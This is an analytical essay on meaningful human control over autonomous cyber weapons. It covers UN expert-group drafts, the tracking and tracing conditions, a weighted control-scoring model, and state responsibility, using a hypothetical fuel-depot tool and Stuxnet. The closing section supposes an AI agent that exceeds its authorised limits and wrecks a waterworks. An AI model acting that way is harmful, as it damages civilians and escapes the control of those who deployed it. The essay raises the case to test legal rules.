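Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides human judgment among three groups. Developers choose the learning method, the training data and what the operator's screen shows. Commanders decide whether to use the system and limit its area, targets and time. Operators guide it, observe it and stop an engagement that is going wrong. The article disputes the common view that the operator is the main safeguard, because operators get tired, trust the machine too much and often cannot keep up with it. In some ways they have the least control of the three, and a commander's limits can matter more than an operator's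 last-minute intervention.

The scheme fits the worked example only loosely, because "command" covers both the authority that approved the campaign and part of the decision to release the tool. But it clearly shows that the operator could not guide, observe or terminate anything after release, so the developers and commanders had to exercise all control beforehand.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini agree that the amount of human control needed depends on the weapon and where it is used, but they would not let each state choose the amount. They argue that human control must always help prevent indiscriminate attacks, keep somebody criminally accountable, and leave decisions about people's lives and property to moral agents. Since nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, they would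 require the strictest levels of control by default and allow less only for exceptions listed in an international agreement.

For cyber tools, the network is probably the most important part of the context. States might agree that a tool confined to a closed military network needs less supervision than one released onto the open internet. Until they agreed, the default would rule out both Stuxnet and the fuel-depot tool. This approach is a cautious answer to how much control is enough, but it depends on states agreeing about the exceptions.

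### What the UN weapons talks agreed

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible instrument. Its December 2025 working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control across the lifecycle". States would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a system could undertake alone. They would also ensure that someone could deactivate the system in time, or that it could deactivate or destroy itself. The fuel-depot tool had only one of these safeguards, a poor limit on the type of target.

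It is doubtful whether the draft would have covered that tool. It described a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. Systems that only damage objects could qualify, but the draft did not mention weapons made only of software. A state that denies that code is a weapon could therefore say that the description does not apply.

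A later draft, circulated in July 2026, required realistic testing and predictable, reliable targeting functions. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called these requirements essential to making human control meaningful. The ICRC objected that the draft no longer restricted autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects, like a bus that carried soldiers in the morning, may be civilian again by the time the weapon strikes. A general-purpose industrial controller is such an object, so if the ICRC's restriction applied to software, an armed force could not let a tool attack such controllers autonomously.

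The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Permanent Representation of Italy to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) described this as agreement among all 128 parties to the convention. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the report to governments the following week. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, he listed a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, measures to reduce risk at various stages of the life cycle, and measures on responsibility.

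The life-cycle measures rest on a requirement that a system's use and anticipated effects "can be understood". A day before the adoption, in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), In den Bosch told delegates that the draft used this wording because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. The weaker wording is a real loss for cyber tools, because the programmers' paragraph explaining that their tool recognised only a controller model would make its effects understandable even if the operator never read it.

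Governments also disagree about what they accepted. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control at every phase of use. Russia told the preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Austria complained there that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found the report weaker than the discussions behind it, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

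The review conference in November 2026 did not open those negotiations. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, a clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and on 21 November states settled for a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold favours a treaty, but CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reported that the agreement left open whether future measures would be binding. Any party can block a decision that needs consensus, so this forum is unlikely to produce Amoroso and Tamburrini's list of agreed exceptions soon.

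### Whose reasons the tool follows

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven published an account of control that covers the whole chain of decisions without counting safeguards. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) treats it as the standard account. The 2018 account has two conditions, *tracking* and *tracing*. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Tracing requires that the system's outcomes lead back to at least one person in the chain who understood the system and its likely effects.

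A simple way to test tracking is to change the reason and see whether the behaviour changes. The authority wanted to damage certain controllers because they served enemy fuel depots. If a relief agency takes over a depot, that reason disappears, but the tool still breaks the controller. If another depot uses a different brand of controller, the reason still applies, but the tool does nothing. The tool responds to model numbers, which matched the authority's reason in 12 cases out of 14. Stuxnet does much better on this test. If Iran had converted the hall at Natanz to another use, the centrifuge drives would have been removed and the worm would have done no damage there.

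Tracking is harder to apply when designers and commanders want different things. Suppose cautious programmers make a tool refuse to act on any network that also runs fire alarms, and a commander then wants to use it to damage a depot whose network runs them. The tool follows the programmers' reasons but not the commander's, and we can't determine from the word "relevant" in the condition whose reasons should prevail.

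One answer is to treat reasons for attacking differently from reasons for holding back. The decision to attack a depot should rest on the commander's reasons, because the commander knows the current situation and is accountable for the attack. A designer's reason for restraint should stand unless the commander knowingly overrides it. A site's civilian status counts even if no one in the chain cares about it, because the law makes it relevant. On this view, the tool in the worked example failed at the water plant even if it did exactly what its programmers intended.

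The programmers knew how their tool recognised a controller, and somebody in intelligence may have known that the waterworks used the same model. Together they may have known enough to prevent the damage, but they would not meet the tracing condition unless they talked to each other. Safeguards therefore do not simply accumulate. The condition is also stricter than a text requiring only that effects "can be understood".

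### A score for the chain

Nayak and colleagues turn the idea of control into a number. They score a cyber system from 0 to 1 on five dimensions, multiply each score by a weight and add the results:

- *Understand* (weight 0.25): how well the state analysed the system's behaviour before using it.
- *Predict* (0.25): how far it could list the targets in advance.
- *Override* (0.30): whether a designated person can abort the operation.
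- *Time* (0.10): how long people have between noticing an action and its becoming irreversible.
- *Audit* (0.10): whether logs survive that someone outside the unit can review.

These dimensions cover most of the chain. Understanding comes largely from design and testing, prediction also depends on deployment, and override and time depend on what happens after release. None of the dimensions covers campaign authorization, so a reckless campaign could score as high as a careful one.

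Stuxnet's scores show how the sum works.

| Dimension | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.1500 |
| Predict | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.1375 |
| Override | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.0870 |
| Time | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.0350 |
| Audit | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.4395 |

The total rounds to 0.44, but Stuxnet scores much better on what people did before release than on what they could do afterwards. It gets about 0.29 of a possible 0.50 for understanding and prediction, and only about 0.12 of a possible 0.40 for override and time. A tool that its makers barely understood but could stop at any moment might also score 0.44, yet it would need quite different remedies.

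Nayak and colleagues compare each total with a threshold:

threshold = (1 − *w*) × *π* + *w* × (1 − 1/*R*)

Here *w* is the weight on override, 0.30. *R* is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm, set at 15, and *π* is the probability that the most civilian-looking possible target is civilian. If *π* is 0.85, the threshold is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.933, or 0.875. If that target is certainly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98.

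All eleven documented operations in the sample score below 0.875, ranging from 0.19 to 0.66. The only system that scores above 0.875 is a hypothetical defensive one, at 0.91.

The formula comes from a hypothetical borderline system that scores 1 − 1/*R* on override and *π* on everything else. It is hard to see why a ratio of 15 between advantage and harm should give an override score of 0.933. The law on proportionality contains no such ratio, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that no court has adopted theirs. A system with perfect scores would also clear the threshold of 0.98 for an attack on a hospital, which the principle of distinction forbids however well anyone controls the weapon. People can therefore be in full control of an unlawful attack, and Nayak and colleagues do warn that clearing the threshold does not certify compliance.

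Nayak and colleagues describe the weights, threshold values and case scores as illustrative. They did not fit them to data, and they have designed a survey of experts but not conducted it. Some scores also fit poorly with the paper's scoring rules. Under those rules, a system with no means of aborting should get 0 for override, but NotPetya gets 0.29 even though they note that it had no built-in abort. Changing that score to 0 would lower NotPetya's total from 0.23 to about 0.14.

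Three instances of a large language model scored the same cases as a partial check. They agreed closely, but they gave no documented operation more than 0.37 and put the imaginary defensive system at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold. Instances of one model may well make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. The finding that past operations left people little control is fairly secure, but small differences between total scores mean very little.

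A total can also pass when one part fails badly. Nayak and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 1 on four dimensions and 0.60 on override. Its total of 0.88 is just over the threshold of 0.875, although its override score is far below the borderline system's 0.933. They therefore require a separate check of each dimension. Stuxnet would need that check too if its target were clearly military. With *π* at 0.20, the threshold would drop to 0.42 and Stuxnet's total of 0.44 would pass, although its override score is less than a third of the borderline system's.

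### Relying on someone else's check

The case for cumulative safeguards depends on each one catching some of what the others miss. Suppose, for illustration, that one careful reviewer has a 70 per cent chance of noticing that a tool could hit a waterworks. Three equally careful reviewers working independently would all miss it less than 3 per cent of the time. But people who know that two others will look at the same file may read it less closely. If each reviewer's chance of noticing falls to 30 per cent, all three will miss the problem about 34 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the 30 per cent for one careful reviewer. This can happen without anyone being lazy. A pilot who trusts the targeting cell to have validated a target, as in Ekelhof's scenario, is usually right to do so.

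This kind of trust works when somebody has done the check. In the worked example, the authority could assume that the operator would confirm the targets. The operator could assume that the programmers had built the tool for military sites, since it came from a military stockpile. The programmers could assume that whoever used the tool would find out where such controllers were. Each assumption is sensible, but together they mean that nobody checks who else owned that model of controller.

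More safeguards might not have helped. The authority can confirm that fuel depots are lawful targets, the testers can confirm that the tool finds the right model every time, and the operator can confirm that every depot on the list is military. Even if all three are correct, their checks would not protect the water plant, because none of them checked for it.

### Adding controls up or requiring a minimum

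An assessor could respond by requiring a minimum mark at each stage, so that a good design cannot make up for a careless release. To compare this with adding up the controls, suppose an assessor marks how well people did the job expected of them at each stage of the worked example. The marks are invented, and the pass mark is 0.5. The right-hand column adds an order that stops the tool and a date on which the tool expires.

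| Stage | As described | With a stop order and an expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign authorization | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tool design | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Deployment | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| After release | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Lowest mark | 0 | 0.6 |

The operation as described passes when control is averaged across the stages, even though nobody could intervene after release. Requiring a minimum level of control at each stage has a clear advantage over averaging, because the operation would then fail. But the improved version passes both tests and could still damage the water plant on the first day.

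Requiring a minimum of human control at each stage is also too strict for some tools. Stuxnet would fail because humans had no control over it after its release inside the enrichment plant. The rule would therefore reject Stuxnet, which recognised its target, but accept a tool that could not tell a depot from a waterworks.

It makes more sense to set a minimum standard for each question that the people exercising control have to answer. They have to establish that the class of target is lawful, how the tool distinguishes a target from a similar machine, who else has such machines and what breaking them would do, and what happens if the facts change. These questions can be answered at different stages. Stuxnet's designers handled target recognition in the code, whereas an operator might handle it by releasing a cruder tool only inside a depot's closed network. A good answer to one question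 could not make up for a missing answer to another. The worked example would therefore fail whatever its average score, because it falls below the minimum on target recognition and on other owners.

This would also make it less likely that everyone relies on somebody else, provided that each question has a named person who must answer it in writing. Just Security similarly concludes that states have to specify who exercises judgement, when and where. But officials can sign a form without thinking, and a list written for worms may leave out the questions that matter most for an AI agent, such as what it will do when the permitted route fails.

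### State responsibility is a separate question

When control is divided among many people, victims can still have someone to hold responsible. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state organ, such as an army, is the conduct of the state. Nayak and colleagues point out that this applies whether a person or a machine performed the individual action. The release of the fuel-depot tool is therefore the state's act, whether the authority, the programmers or the operator had most control over it.

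Control does matter when a state acts through a private group, because the test under Article 8 is whether the group acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" and held that financing and equipping a force, and even selecting its targets, were not enough. In the debate on autonomous weapons, by contrast, selecting the targets is a central part of human control. Because "control" means different things in the two fields, a finding about one kind of control cannot settle whether the other kind was present.

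Attributing an act to a state does not make the act unlawful. The damage at the water plant is attributable to the state, but whether the state broke the law depends largely on what its people could have foreseen and which precautions they took. A state can be responsible for an attack whether or not anyone controlled it properly.

Nayak and colleagues propose a treaty clause that joins the two questions again. A state would be responsible for harm that its autonomous cyber system caused within the limits of its authorization, unless it proved both that the system scored above the threshold at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. This defence would fail for the fuel-depot tool, which did exactly what it was programmed to do. It could, however, excuse a state whose AI agent scored above the threshold but exceeded its limits and wrecked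 a waterworks. Existing law attributes soldiers' official conduct to the state even when they exceed their orders, and it is hard to see why a state should answer for less when it uses software instead.
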